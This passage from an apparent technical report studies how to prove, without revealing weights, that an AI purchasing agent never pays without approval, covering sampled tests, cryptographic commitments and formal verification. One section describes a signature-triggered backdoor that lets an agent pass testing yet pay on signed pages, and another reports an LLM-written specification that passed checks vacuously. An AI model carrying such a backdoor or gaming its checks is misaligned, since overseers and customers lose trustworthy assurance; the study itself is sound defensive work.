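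The verifier shouldn't choose the seed alone either, since it could search for one that produces a page on which it has already seen the agent fail. To share the choice, the verifier commits to a string $s_V$, the developer publishes $c$ together with a string $s_D$, and the verifier then opens $s_V$. The seed is $s_V \oplus s_D$, which neither party can control.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a public source of timestamped random bits. It also describes a version without such a source, in which the prover gets random bits by hashing its own commitments. That version is unsafe for a sampling test, because the developer can change the random string $r$ in its commitment, get a new hash and therefore a new test, and repeat this in private. If the developer can make a trillion attempts, keeping the chance of a false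 pass at 5% takes about 306,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

Even with a seed from the verifier, a developer that can discard failed tests will eventually pass. After a failure, it might say nothing, blame a crash, or commit to the same weights again with a new $r$. The verifier therefore has to register each commitment before it issues a seed and treat silence as a failure. It can allow further attempts if it halves the allowed chance of a false pass each time. Starting at 2.5% keeps the total chance below 5%. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the first attempt then takes about 37,000 runs and the fifth about 65,000. This only works if all auditors share one register; otherwise the developer can take each new attempt to a different auditor.

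### Two sources of error

Let $\theta$ be the violation probability that the test should catch. The developer fixed the weights before it saw the seed, so if the committed agent has $p \ge \theta$ in the simulator, at most a fraction $(1-\theta)^N$ of random seeds give a clean sample. For any other seed, the developer would have to prove a false statement or open the commitment to different weights. For every developer with limited computing power, this gives

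$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}] \ \le\ (1-\theta)^N + \varepsilon_{\text{crypto}}.$$

The first term is the sampling error. The second covers the chance of forging a proof, the chance of finding a second set of weights for the same commitment, and any difference between the generator's output and true randomness.

With $\theta$ = 1 in 10,000 and $N$ = 30,000, the sampling error is 5%. A typical cryptographic error is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A stronger proof system would therefore not noticeably reduce the total error, whereas 16,000 more runs would cut it to 1%. The sampling error can be so much larger because a developer gets only one seed per registered attempt but can try to forge a proof as often as it likes on its own computers.

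If the developer proves each run separately, the chances of forgery add up. With 30,000 proofs, each with a $2^{-128}$ chance of forgery, the total chance is at most about $2^{-113}$, which is still negligible. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues make a similar calculation for proofs of training, where millions of steps reduce security by about 25 bits.

An agent that never violates the rule always passes, but an agent with $p$ = 1 in 30,000, a third of the threshold, fails 63% of the time. The more lenient test, which allows at most one violation in 47,000 runs, passes this agent about 54% of the time. For this test, the proof adds up the monitor's verdicts and shows that the total is at most 1, without revealing whether it is 0 or 1.

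### A polynomial-time check with a hidden model

The proof of Nayebi's Proposition 5 lacked a way to run the randomised test when the verifier doesn't have the weights, and this protocol supplies one. Once the seed is public, the test is a deterministic computation, so "the test with seed $s$ accepts the agent in $c$" is an NP statement whose witness is the weights and $r$. Any zero-knowledge argument of knowledge for NP can prove it.

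The number of messages stays constant. A SNARK requires three: the commitment, the seed and the proof. Goldreich and Krawczyk's limit on three-message protocols doesn't apply, because the SNARK relies on a random oracle or a reference string. With Feige and Shamir's four-message argument, the verifier can send the seed with its first message, so the total is five messages including the commitment.

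Like the corrected form of Proposition 5, the protocol distinguishes $p = 0$ from $p \ge \theta$, but only against developers with limited computing power. The verifier learns a single bit, as Nayebi intended, but that bit means only that the agent passed this test in this simulator.

### What 30,000 runs cost

Wang and colleagues reported 0.40 seconds of proving per token for GPT-2 on a 512-token transcript. For 30,000 such runs, that comes to

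$$30{,}000 \times 512 \times 0.40\ \text{s} \approx 6.1\ \text{million seconds} \approx 71\ \text{days}$$

if one machine produces the proofs one after another. A less demanding threshold shortens this in proportion: ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about a week, and 1 in 100 takes 17 hours. A targeted test is cheaper still. The 59 runs that would probably reveal the countdown defect, with timers on half the pages, take about three and a half hours to prove.

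If 512 tokens are spread over 50 steps, each step gets only about ten. The table gives estimates for more capable models, calculated by multiplying the published times of the two faster systems from the previous section by 30,000.

| System | Model and length of run | 30,000 runs on one processor | Why it doesn't yet suit this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 71 days | the model is too weak |
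| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 138 days, about $8,400 | the proofs leak the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 3 days | by default, each proof checks one token |

Sable's leak matters more in an audit than in a dispute over one purchase, because a single audit of 30,000 runs exceeds the roughly 20,000 proofs that would expose the model. These figures exclude the simulator and the monitor.

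**Parallel hardware** reduces the elapsed time but not the total computation. The runs don't depend on one another, so 1,000 machines could finish the 71-day job in about 1.7 hours.

**Batching** reduces the total work because every run uses the same weights, so the developer can commit to them once and combine many checks against that commitment into one. FlashProve's time is already based on batches of 24. Larger batches don't remove the work that each token adds.

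### Proving only some of the runs

A developer could also run all 30,000 tests, commit to the transcripts and prove only a random subset that the verifier picks afterwards. This cuts proving time but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

Suppose the agent violates the rule in three of the 30,000 runs. The developer replaces those three transcripts with invented ones, and the verifier asks for proofs of 3,000 runs chosen at random. The chance that the verifier picks at least one of the three is $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$. The developer avoids detection exactly when the subset contains no violating run, so proving 3,000 of 30,000 runs gives the same assurance as testing only 3,000 runs.

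Partial proving works well against cheating on a large scale. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed an audit that catches providers who serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. Even if the check on a single bad response catches it only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audited requests are enough for a 95% chance of detection:

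$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000.$$

This makes little difference to a service that handles billions of requests a day, and their prototype slowed the servers by about 1%. Falsifying three runs in 30,000 means cheating on 0.01% of them, a thousandth of the rate they assume.

Other systems sample within each run. In *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, the prover commits to the model, the inputs and every intermediate value. The verifier then chooses which inputs and layers the prover must prove. This has the same weakness, since a developer might need to falsify only one layer of one run. In *NanoZK* (2026), the prover makes a proof for every layer and the verifier checks only some, which saves time for the verifier but not the prover. The paper warns that a prover who learns the selection before committing to all the proofs can tamper with the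 unchecked layers undetected.

### Systems that prove test results

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call this task verifiable testing. They define it as proving that a reported score, such as accuracy, comes from the committed model on a declared data set. The definition doesn't require the data to be new to the developer.

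Early systems had the same gap. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a general tool that proves each model output separately and bundles the proofs into a certificate. Users can later challenge the provider to prove that a given answer came from the certified weights. The simplest bundle exposes every test output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model, so the paper also proposes a proof that reveals only the final score. For the largest language model in its examples, which had 250,000 weights, proving took 2,781 seconds per token and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. At that speed, proving 30,000 runs of 512 tokens would take about 1,350 years.

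Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit the same year. The developer proves that the committed weights came from training on a committed data set, and then answers questions about either. In one audit, they drew random samples inside the proof to estimate how a small recommender system ranked an item. Estimating the item's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. These sample sizes give 90% confidence under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average falls from the true average. By the same formula, measuring a violation rate to within 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million samples, so it is far cheaper to prove that a sample contains no violations.

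ZkAudit's formal security analysis shows that its proofs are zero-knowledge arguments of knowledge. They hide the weights and data but not the model's architecture.

The closest existing system to the protocol above is *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026). The auditor fixes a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores, but chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the committed model's score on those texts. The proof is sound against a malicious developer with limited computing power, and zero-knowledge against an auditor who follows the protocol but tries to learn the weights from the messages.

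*zkLLMPoT* reports proving times, on 512 tokens, of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, not from a complete proof. At 131 seconds each, 30,000 texts would take about 45 days, less than zkAgent needs for GPT-2. But *zkLLMPoT* measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, with no tools or environment. One suggested use is a safety check on texts that the model should refuse, which is much simpler than checking an agent over 50 steps of shopping.

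| System | Model | Published cost | When the developer learns the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 2,781 s per token | before committing, if the benchmark is public |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | small recommender | $10.59 for 14,979 samples | public randomness can fix the sample after the commitment |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 13 billion weights | 131 s per 512 tokens, main operations only | after committing |

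*FairZK* (2025) derives a bound on a model's unfairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs, and proves the bound for a hidden model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. It uses no test data, so it has no sampling error, but applying it to the payment rule would require a similar bound on what a language model can do over 50 steps.

Scaramuzza and colleagues compared full zero-knowledge audits with methods that need less computation, and concluded that full zero-knowledge proofs make sense for audits on demand rather than for continuous checks of live traffic. A test before each release is an audit on demand.

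### Triggers that testing cannot find

The countdown defect is accidental and common enough for a large sample to catch, but a dishonest developer could plant one that is much harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will reveal.

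One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Adapted to the purchasing agent, the construction might have the agent check whether certain characters on a product page form a valid signature of the rest of the page. If they do, the agent pays without approval, and otherwise it behaves perfectly. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing such a page, whether it picks pages at random or adapts each one to the agent's earlier answers. A shop that works with the developer can produce one whenever it likes. Seeing some of these pages doesn't help the tester sign a new one.

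Such an agent passes the 30,000-run test, and the proof is correct, because its violation probability on simulated pages is far below 1 in 10,000. It can still commit violations in real shops, which differ from the simulation. A passed test is therefore good evidence against faults that occur by chance at a rate above $\theta$, but almost no evidence against a fault the developer hid on purpose. The single-run claim still protects a customer after the fact, because the developer could not prove that the triggered run complied.

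Access to the weights might not be enough to find a backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors that no efficient program can detect, even given the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random choices. Their proof does not cover the networks behind language models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that if a backdoor's trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of its training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too, because training is itself a way of learning it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both attacker and defender could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one. The result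 limits what outsiders can hide by slipping bad examples into a developer's data. It doesn't help with a hidden model, because the verifier has neither the weights nor examples of the trigger, and the developer can write the rule into the weights directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a partial defence that adds random noise to the input before the model sees it. The purchasing agent's runtime could similarly reword each page, which would break a signature that depends on exact characters. But a developer who knows how the runtime rewords pages can design a trigger that still works.

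The other defence is for the developer to train the model with random choices supplied by the verifier, and to prove how it did so. This rules out tampering with the randomness, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving inference. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a modest image classifier. Even with such a proof, the developer can still choose the training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoned data among the attacks that ZkAudit does not prevent.

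## Proving that every run within the horizon complies

Random tests miss a backdoor that only a signed page can trigger, but a single such page makes it false that every run complies. To prove that every run complies, a developer needs a certificate that covers all runs at once. Engineers can produce such certificates for circuits, communication protocols and small neural networks, and since 2022 cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs for several kinds of certificate.

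### Unrolling the agent into one formula

Bounded model checking turns the question "can anything go wrong within $H$ steps?" into a single Boolean formula. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) traces the method to 1999. Let $s_t$ be the combined state of the agent, its environment and the monitor after step $t$. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Init}(s_0)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathrm{Trans}(s_t, s_{t+1})\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{t=0}^{H}\mathrm{Bad}(s_t).$$

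$\mathrm{Init}$ describes the allowed starting states, $\mathrm{Trans}$ links each state to its possible successors, and $\mathrm{Bad}$ marks a violation. Any solution gives a violating run step by step. If the formula has no solution, every run complies up to step $H$.

A two-step version of the purchasing agent is small enough to unroll by hand. Suppose the agent has one bit of memory, $b_t$, which is true when the agent remembers an approval after step $t$. Let $y_t$ mean that the agent pays at step $t$, and $z_1$ that an approval arrives at step 1. The user's instruction does not count as an approval. The formula then consists of six clauses that must all be true together.

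| No. | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\neg b_0$ | the agent starts with no approval in memory |
| 2 | $\neg y_1 \vee b_0$ | it pays at step 1 only if it remembers an approval |
| 3 | $\neg b_1 \vee b_0 \vee z_1$ | it remembers an approval after step 1 only if it already did or one has just arrived |
| 4 | $\neg y_2 \vee b_1$ | it pays at step 2 only if it remembers an approval |
| 5 | $y_1 \vee y_2$ | it pays at step 1 or step 2 |
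| 6 | $y_1 \vee \neg z_1$ | it pays at step 1, or no approval arrives at step 1 |

Clauses 2 and 4 are copies of the same payment rule. Clauses 5 and 6 together describe a violation, in which the agent pays either at step 1, when no approval can have arrived, or at step 2 when no approval arrived at step 1.

The six clauses have no solution. Since $b_0$ is false, clause 2 makes $y_1$ false. Clause 5 then makes $y_2$ true, and clause 4 makes $b_1$ true. Clause 3 now requires $z_1$ to be true, but clause 6 rules that out.

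We can give this agent the countdown defect by letting $c_0$ mean that the first page shows a timer and changing clause 2 to $\neg y_1 \vee b_0 \vee c_0$. The formula now has a solution in which $c_0$ and $y_1$ are both true, meaning the agent sees a timer and pays. A solver can find this run no matter how rare timers are, because the formula contains no probabilities.

The 50-step formula contains 50 copies of the agent's rules. A solver usually starts with a horizon of one step and extends it to 50. According to *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025), this is faster than solving each horizon separately, because the solver can reuse results from shorter horizons. The method also works on software. For example, *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) unrolls a model of a processor executing a program.

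### Refutations that anyone can check

A bug in a solver can make it report "no solution" when a solution exists. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* that modern solvers run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and can contain subtle bugs. Solvers therefore also output a refutation, which is a proof that the formula has no solution.

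The simplest kind uses one rule, called resolution. If one clause contains $x$ and another contains $\neg x$, then at least one of their remaining literals must be true (a literal is a variable or its negation). For the two-step agent, seven applications are enough:

| No. | From clauses | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 and 2 | $\neg y_1$ |
| 8 | 5 and 7 | $y_2$ |
| 9 | 6 and 7 | $\neg z_1$ |
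| 10 | 4 and 8 | $b_1$ |
| 11 | 3 and 10 | $b_0 \vee z_1$ |
| 12 | 1 and 11 | $z_1$ |
| 13 | 9 and 12 | the empty clause |

The empty clause has no literals to make it true, so the original six clauses cannot all be true. A short program can check each line regardless of how the solver found it.

Exact checking is coNP-hard, so some compliant agents almost certainly have no short refutation. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) points out that resolution proofs are also often huge in practice. Solvers now mostly use more compact formats. A DRAT proof lists the clauses the solver added and deleted, and the checker must work out why each addition was allowed. The newer LRAT format adds hints that speed up checking.

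### Circuits with a public horizon

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can produce proofs that a fixed program accepts. In each of its eight hardware safety tasks, the verifier publishes a circuit, a forbidden output called "bad" and a horizon of 20 to 48 steps, and compiles them into the formula above. The AI agent has ten minutes to submit a DRAT refutation of up to 16 megabytes, and a standard checker accepts or rejects it.

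One of the circuits shares a resource among six or seven clients by passing a token around. Its "bad" output switches on if two clients receive the resource at once. The clients' requests are free inputs, so an accepted proof covers every possible sequence of requests over 20 to 22 steps. A proof about the purchasing agent would similarly have to cover everything a shop might send.

If the checker accepts, no run within the horizon switches on "bad". This guarantee relies on the compiler, the file hashes and the checker, but not on whoever wrote the proof. A developer could let an untrusted AI system search for certificates, since a wrong one would fail the check. On an enlarged set of 16 hardware tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted proof for 12 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra for 4.3. Terra's average rose to 8.7 when it was given a study guide that Sol had written from its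 attempts at other proof tasks.

These circuits are safe for runs of any length. In the token circuit, exactly one client holds the token at the start, and passing it on keeps this true, so two clients can never receive the resource together. The other circuits have similar invariants. A short argument by induction would therefore prove more than a refutation for 22 steps does.

### Hiding the refutation

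Shu and colleagues' verifier sees both the circuit and the proof. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, showed how to keep the proof secret. Their protocol, ZKUNSAT, works as follows:

1. Each literal has a public number. The prover encodes a clause as a polynomial whose roots are the numbers of its literals, so $b_0 \vee z_1$ becomes $(X - \beta)(X - \zeta)$, where $\beta$ and $\zeta$ are the numbers of $b_0$ and $z_1$.
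2. The prover commits to the polynomials of all the clauses, including the derived ones.
3. For each derived clause, it fetches the two earlier clauses from a committed array without revealing their positions, and proves that the resolution step is valid.
4. It proves that the last clause is empty.

The prover uses polynomial division to show that a derivation step is valid. Clause 11 follows from clauses 3 and 10 by removing $\neg b_1$ from clause 3 and $b_1$ from clause 10. Every literal of clause 3 except $\neg b_1$ must therefore appear in clause 11. This holds if the polynomial of clause 3 divides the product of clause 11's polynomial and $(X - n)$, where $n$ is the number that represents $\neg b_1$. The prover commits to the quotient and proves that the multiplication is correct, then does the same for clause 10. The derived clause may contain extra literals, which is harmless because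 they only weaken it.

The verifier learns the number of steps and the size of the largest clause, but not the refutation. Luo and colleagues used the protocol on formulas from the verification of Linux drivers and Intel cryptography modules. According to a talk announcement from Purdue PL (2024), driver formulas took under 300 seconds.

Memory is the main obstacle for larger formulas. Karthikeyan and colleagues tried ZKUNSAT on 510 refutations of formulas from a 2002 solver competition, with a 32-gigabyte memory limit. It verified 220 and ran out of memory on the rest. Modern solvers record a long chain of resolutions as one line, but ZKUNSAT commits separately to every intermediate clause. Checking whole chains saves memory but reveals their lengths. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore cut or padded every chain to 16 resolutions, which raised the number of verified refutations to 357.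 The developer must choose one length without looking at the proof and keep to it, because running the protocol on the same proof with several lengths can reveal how long the original chains were.

A greater difficulty for the purchasing agent is that the unrolled formula is public and contains the agent's rules, so publishing it would disclose the agent. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the approach to formulas in theories richer than Boolean logic, which suit software better, but the formula is still public and only the proof is secret. To protect the agent, the developer has to hide part of the formula.

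### Zero-Knowledge Model Checking

Berrang and colleagues keep the system secret and publish the certificate, a ranking function $V$ showing that the system meets a public specification. The specification can be any formula of linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A standard construction turns the formula's negation into an automaton that reads a run alongside the system. Some of the automaton's transitions are marked, and the run violates the specification exactly when the automaton can take marked transitions infinitely often.

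$V$ assigns each pair of a system state and an automaton state either a natural number or infinity. It has to meet three conditions:

1. $V$ is finite at the start.
2. Once finite, $V$ never increases along a transition.
3. $V$ falls by at least one whenever the automaton takes a marked transition.

A natural number cannot decrease forever, so no run can violate the specification. In one of Berrang and colleagues' examples, a program opens a network connection and must not wait forever for a reply. It makes at most three attempts, each with a limited delay, and $V$ decreases as the program uses up its delays and attempts.

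For a safety property, $V$ reduces to an invariant. It can be 0 in every state that the invariant allows and infinite in all others. For example, if the purchasing agent's three monitor states, *waiting*, *approved* and *violated*, described the whole system, we could set $V = 0$ for *waiting* and *approved*, and $V = \infty$ for *violated*.

The explicit-state scheme then works by listing what must not exist. There are nine possible transitions between three states, counting those from a state to itself. From the public $V$, both parties can work out that only two would break the certificate, *waiting* to *violated* and *approved* to *violated*. The developer commits to a polynomial $p$ that equals 1 at the number of each real transition and 0 at the others. If the two forbidden transitions have numbers 3 and 6, the developer must prove that

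$$p(3) = p(6) = 0,$$

which holds exactly when $(X-3)(X-6)$ divides $p$. A second polynomial shows in the same way that the system does not start in *violated*. The verifier learns that the forbidden transitions are absent, but not which of the other seven the system has.

Covering every possible transition is what makes the prover's work grow with the square of the number of states.

### Linear rules instead of a list of states

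The symbolic scheme avoids listing states. It requires whole-number variables and rules that are linear inequalities. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend at most \$40 in total, and its secret rule is to buy a \$6 item only while its total $x$ is at most \$30. Let $x'$ be the total afterwards. A purchase that breaks the limit would have to satisfy

$$x \le 30, \qquad x' - x \le 6, \qquad -x' \le -41.$$

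The last inequality means the new total is at least \$41. Adding all three gives $0 \le -5$, which is impossible, so no such purchase exists. By Farkas' lemma, whenever linear inequalities have no rational solution, some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction like this one, where every multiplier is 1.

The developer commits to the secret inequalities and the multipliers, then proves that the left-hand sides cancel and the right-hand side is negative. The verifier doesn't learn the numbers 30 and 6. The scheme accepts only whole-number multipliers up to a fixed size, so it can fail to prove some true claims, but it remains sound.

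A real task produces hundreds or thousands of these obligations, one for each combination of a rule, an automaton transition and cases of $V$. The developer merges their matrix calculations by multiplying the data of obligation $i$ by $r^{c_i}$, where $r$ is a random challenge, and adding the results. Multiplying two such sums also multiplies data from different obligations, so the exponents $c_i$ must keep these mixed terms separate from each obligation's own product. With exponents 0, 1 and 2, the middle obligation's own product and the mixed terms from the other two both contribute to $r^2$, so a cheating developer could use the mixed terms to cancel an error. Exponents 0, 1, 3 and 4 are safe because none of them lies halfway between two others.

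The table gives some of Berrang and colleagues' measurements on a 32-processor machine, with a two-hour limit. "Listing" is the time to enumerate the forbidden states and transitions.

| Task | States | Explicit: listing / proving / checking | Symbolic: obligations / proving / checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection | $2^{9.6}$ | 57 s / 6 s / 0.6 s | 260 / 1 min / 10 s |
| Requesting a network address, short waits | $2^{11.8}$ | 31 min / 1 min / 38 s | 2,847 / 25 min / 3 min |
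| Requesting a network address, long waits | $2^{20.9}$ | not run | 2,847 / 25 min / 3 min |
| Scheduling five processes | $2^{10.2}$ | 33 min / 12 s / 3 s | 38,427 / out of memory / – |

At $2^{12.6}$ states, listing them took 65 minutes, and the explicit prover then ran out of memory. The symbolic scheme took the same time for the network-address task with about 3,600 states as with two million, because longer waits change the numbers in the rules but not how many rules there are. But the symbolic prover ran out of memory on the scheduler, which has only about 1,200 states, because it has so many obligations.

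These proofs cover infinite runs, with no horizon, and some establish properties, such as "never waits forever", that no bounded check can express. They are feasible because the system either has few states or follows linear rules. Bounding the horizon and restricting the system are therefore alternative ways to make it tractable to prove that every run complies.

Adding a horizon could even make these proofs harder. Expressing "within 50 steps" would require adding a counter with 51 values to the system's state, which would multiply the number of states by 51 and the explicit prover's work by about 2,600. If the scheme can handle 4,000 states, the system itself could have fewer than 80.

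### Bounds on a hidden neural network

A neural network has far too many possible inputs to list, and the function it computes isn't linear. CROWN, an algorithm that many neural-network verifiers use, bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions that are valid for a limited range of inputs. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving CROWN's bounds about a network without revealing its weights.

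The property it proves is local robustness. Let $f_c(x)$ be the score that the network gives to option $c$ on input $x$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ against option $t$ if

$$f_t(x) \le f_c(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

If $c$ is "request approval" and $t$ is "pay", the network scores "request approval" higher than "pay" on the page $x_0$ and on every input whose numbers each lie within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding numbers in $x_0$. There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing cannot establish this.

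A tiny network shows how CROWN works. Let the input $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the scores be

$$\text{pay} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1), \qquad \text{ask} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x+3),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Bounding each score separately isn't enough. "Pay" can reach 3 and "ask" can be as low as 1, so "pay" might seem able to win by 2.

CROWN keeps track of the fact that both scores depend on the same $x$. The input to the first ReLU lies between $-1$ and $3$. On that range, ReLU never rises above the straight line through its endpoints, $\tfrac34(z+1)$. Substituting $z = 2x+1$ gives $\text{pay} \le 1.5x + 1.5$. The input to the second ReLU is always positive, so "ask" is exactly $2x + 3$. Therefore

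$$\text{pay} - \text{ask} \ \le\ -0.5x - 1.5 \ \le\ -1,$$

and "ask" always wins by at least 1. In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the scores and works backwards, replacing each nonlinear unit with a line and each layer's input with its formula, until the bound depends only on $x$.

To prove this in zero knowledge, the developer runs CROWN normally, then commits to the weights and all the intermediate bounds. The proof covers the matrix arithmetic and the validity of each line, but not the search for good lines. For ReLU's upper line, checking both ends of the range is enough. An S-shaped function such as tanh might cross a line between the endpoints. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an endpoint or where their slopes match. The slopes match at no more than two points, so the proof needs four checks per line.

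The largest ReLU network in the tests had 2.9 million weights and classified handwritten digits. On one processor core, proving took 226 seconds and verification took 9.6 seconds. With tanh instead of ReLU, proving took 334 seconds and verification took 14.3 seconds. CROWN alone took less than half a second. FairProof, an earlier system, could only handle networks with about 100 weights. For a small controller that chooses actions for a simulated lunar lander, proving took 37 seconds and verification took 1.5 seconds.

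These figures come from versions of the underlying protocols that are not yet zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect the zero-knowledge versions to increase proving time by a small constant factor. The proof also applies to a whole-number approximation of the network, and they tested the effect of rounding only by experiment. Azkaban, which another group developed at the same time, has proven bounds on rounding errors but takes more time and produces larger proofs. CROWN can fail to certify a robust network, and the tests used only inputs it had already certified.

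Local robustness is also much narrower than the payment rule. Adding a countdown timer to a page may change many of the input numbers by more than $\varepsilon$, so a proof about the original page wouldn't cover the changed one.

### From one step to fifty

To extend one-step bounds to a whole run, a developer would compute a set that contains every state the agent and the shop could reach after step 1, use that set as the input range for step 2, and so on. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess grows with each step.

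The effect can be large even in a simple system. Suppose the state is a point in the plane and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of possible states keeps its size as it rotates. But if the developer encloses the rotated square in an upright one after every step, the enclosure's sides grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time. After 50 steps, the enclosure is $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as wide as the true set of states. It would almost certainly include a forbidden state, so the check would be inconclusive even though the system is safe.

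Treating all 50 steps as one deep network avoids the boxes, because CROWN can then track how later states depend on the first input. But CROWN's running time grows like $m^2n^3$ for $m$ layers of $n$ units, so 50 times as many layers take about 2,500 times as long. Proving would take about six and a half days for the 2.9-million-weight network. The looseness of the individual lines would still accumulate, and the network would also have to include the shop.

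Language models add another difficulty because they choose one token at a time. If the bounds can't determine which of two tokens the model picks, the developer has to check both continuations, so the number to check can double with every token.

### Verifying the wrapper instead of the model

A developer can avoid analysing the network by proving that the software around it blocks every forbidden action. The earlier proof for a payment blocker was done by hand, using an invariant. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used the verification language Dafny to prove this by machine for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

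A procedure with no body stands in for the model and may return any action of a declared type. Dafny must therefore prove that the policy holds for every action the procedure could return, in any order. The proof links two descriptions of the framework, an abstract one that obviously follows the policy and a detailed one of how the framework operates. It shows that the two start in matching states and that every step in the detailed description matches a step in the abstract one with the same action. By induction, the detailed description follows the policy in runs of any length.

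PocketFlow's policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The wrapper enforces the horizon through this step limit. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

For the purchasing agent, the wrapper would check every proposed payment with the monitor for the stricter payment rule and send only the ones that comply. A backdoor could still make the model propose an unapproved payment when its input includes a signed page, but the wrapper would reject the proposal. The proof doesn't use the weights, so the developer can keep them secret without cryptography.

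The wrapper contains little that a competitor could use, so a developer could publish it along with its proof. If the wrapper's rules are confidential, the developer could instead try Zero-Knowledge Model Checking, since the wrapper may be small enough for it.

As with the earlier payment blocker, the customer still needs evidence that every external effect of the deployed agent passes through the wrapper. Moon and Varshney add that allowing a very general action, such as running any shell command, weakens the guarantee, because the wrapper would have to determine what each command does.

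The policy must also state the intended requirement. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and added three automatic checks to catch specifications that were too weak. For one workflow, their template had no field for the sensitive operation. A version of the pipeline that could read the framework's code left the nearest field empty, so the safety condition held trivially. The result passed all three checks and Dafny's verification without restricting that operation. A regulator therefore has to read the specification even when a machine has checked the proof.

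### The distance to frontier language models

Anthropic's FlashProve produced an inference proof for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 138,000 times as many weights as the largest network in PANDA's tests. That proof covers one calculation, whereas a proof about every run has to cover all possible inputs. PANDA also supports only feed-forward networks, which lack the attention layers that language models use to relate different parts of a text.

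Even without attention, proofs for large networks would take a long time. A feed-forward network with ten times as many layers as PANDA's largest, each ten times as wide, would have about 4 billion weights. By the $m^2n^3$ formula, one proof would take 100,000 times as long, or about 260 days on one core, and would cover only a single step near a single input.

Unrolling is even less practical. Even if each of the roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations in the purchasing agent's run needed only one clause, the formula would have about 100 million times as many clauses as the two million that Karthikeyan and colleagues' configuration of ZKUNSAT could index.

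Moon and Varshney cite BEAVER, which computes guaranteed bounds on how often a language model's output meets conditions such as not leaking personal data. These bounds cover the text a model produces but not 50 steps of interaction with a shop.

For an agent built on a frontier model, we can therefore prove today that every run complies only for rules that its wrapper can enforce, such as the payment rule.

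## What an accepted proof does not establish, and other ways to check in confidence

Suppose a regulator has accepted one proof that the purchasing agent passed a 30,000-run test and another that its wrapper blocks unapproved payments. Both proofs concern a committed program, a written rule and a description of the environment. Customers use a running service, so the proofs protect them only if several further assumptions hold.

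### The certified agent and the deployed agent

A commitment fixes the weights, prompts and tools that the developer tested, but the developer could still serve customers a different agent. Luck and colleagues describe the standard remedy, in which the auditor approves the commitment and the developer then proves to each customer that the committed model produced the customer's answer.

Proving every run would be expensive, since Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It would be cheaper for the developer to sign every reply when sending it, and for customers to demand proofs of randomly chosen runs afterwards. If the developer uses a different agent in 1% of runs, checking 300 random runs has a 95% chance of exposing it. For an open model, those proofs would cost about $84, at Sable's price of about 28 cents per run. Random checks would rarely expose a different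 agent used for only one customer, so each customer needs the right to demand a proof about their own run.

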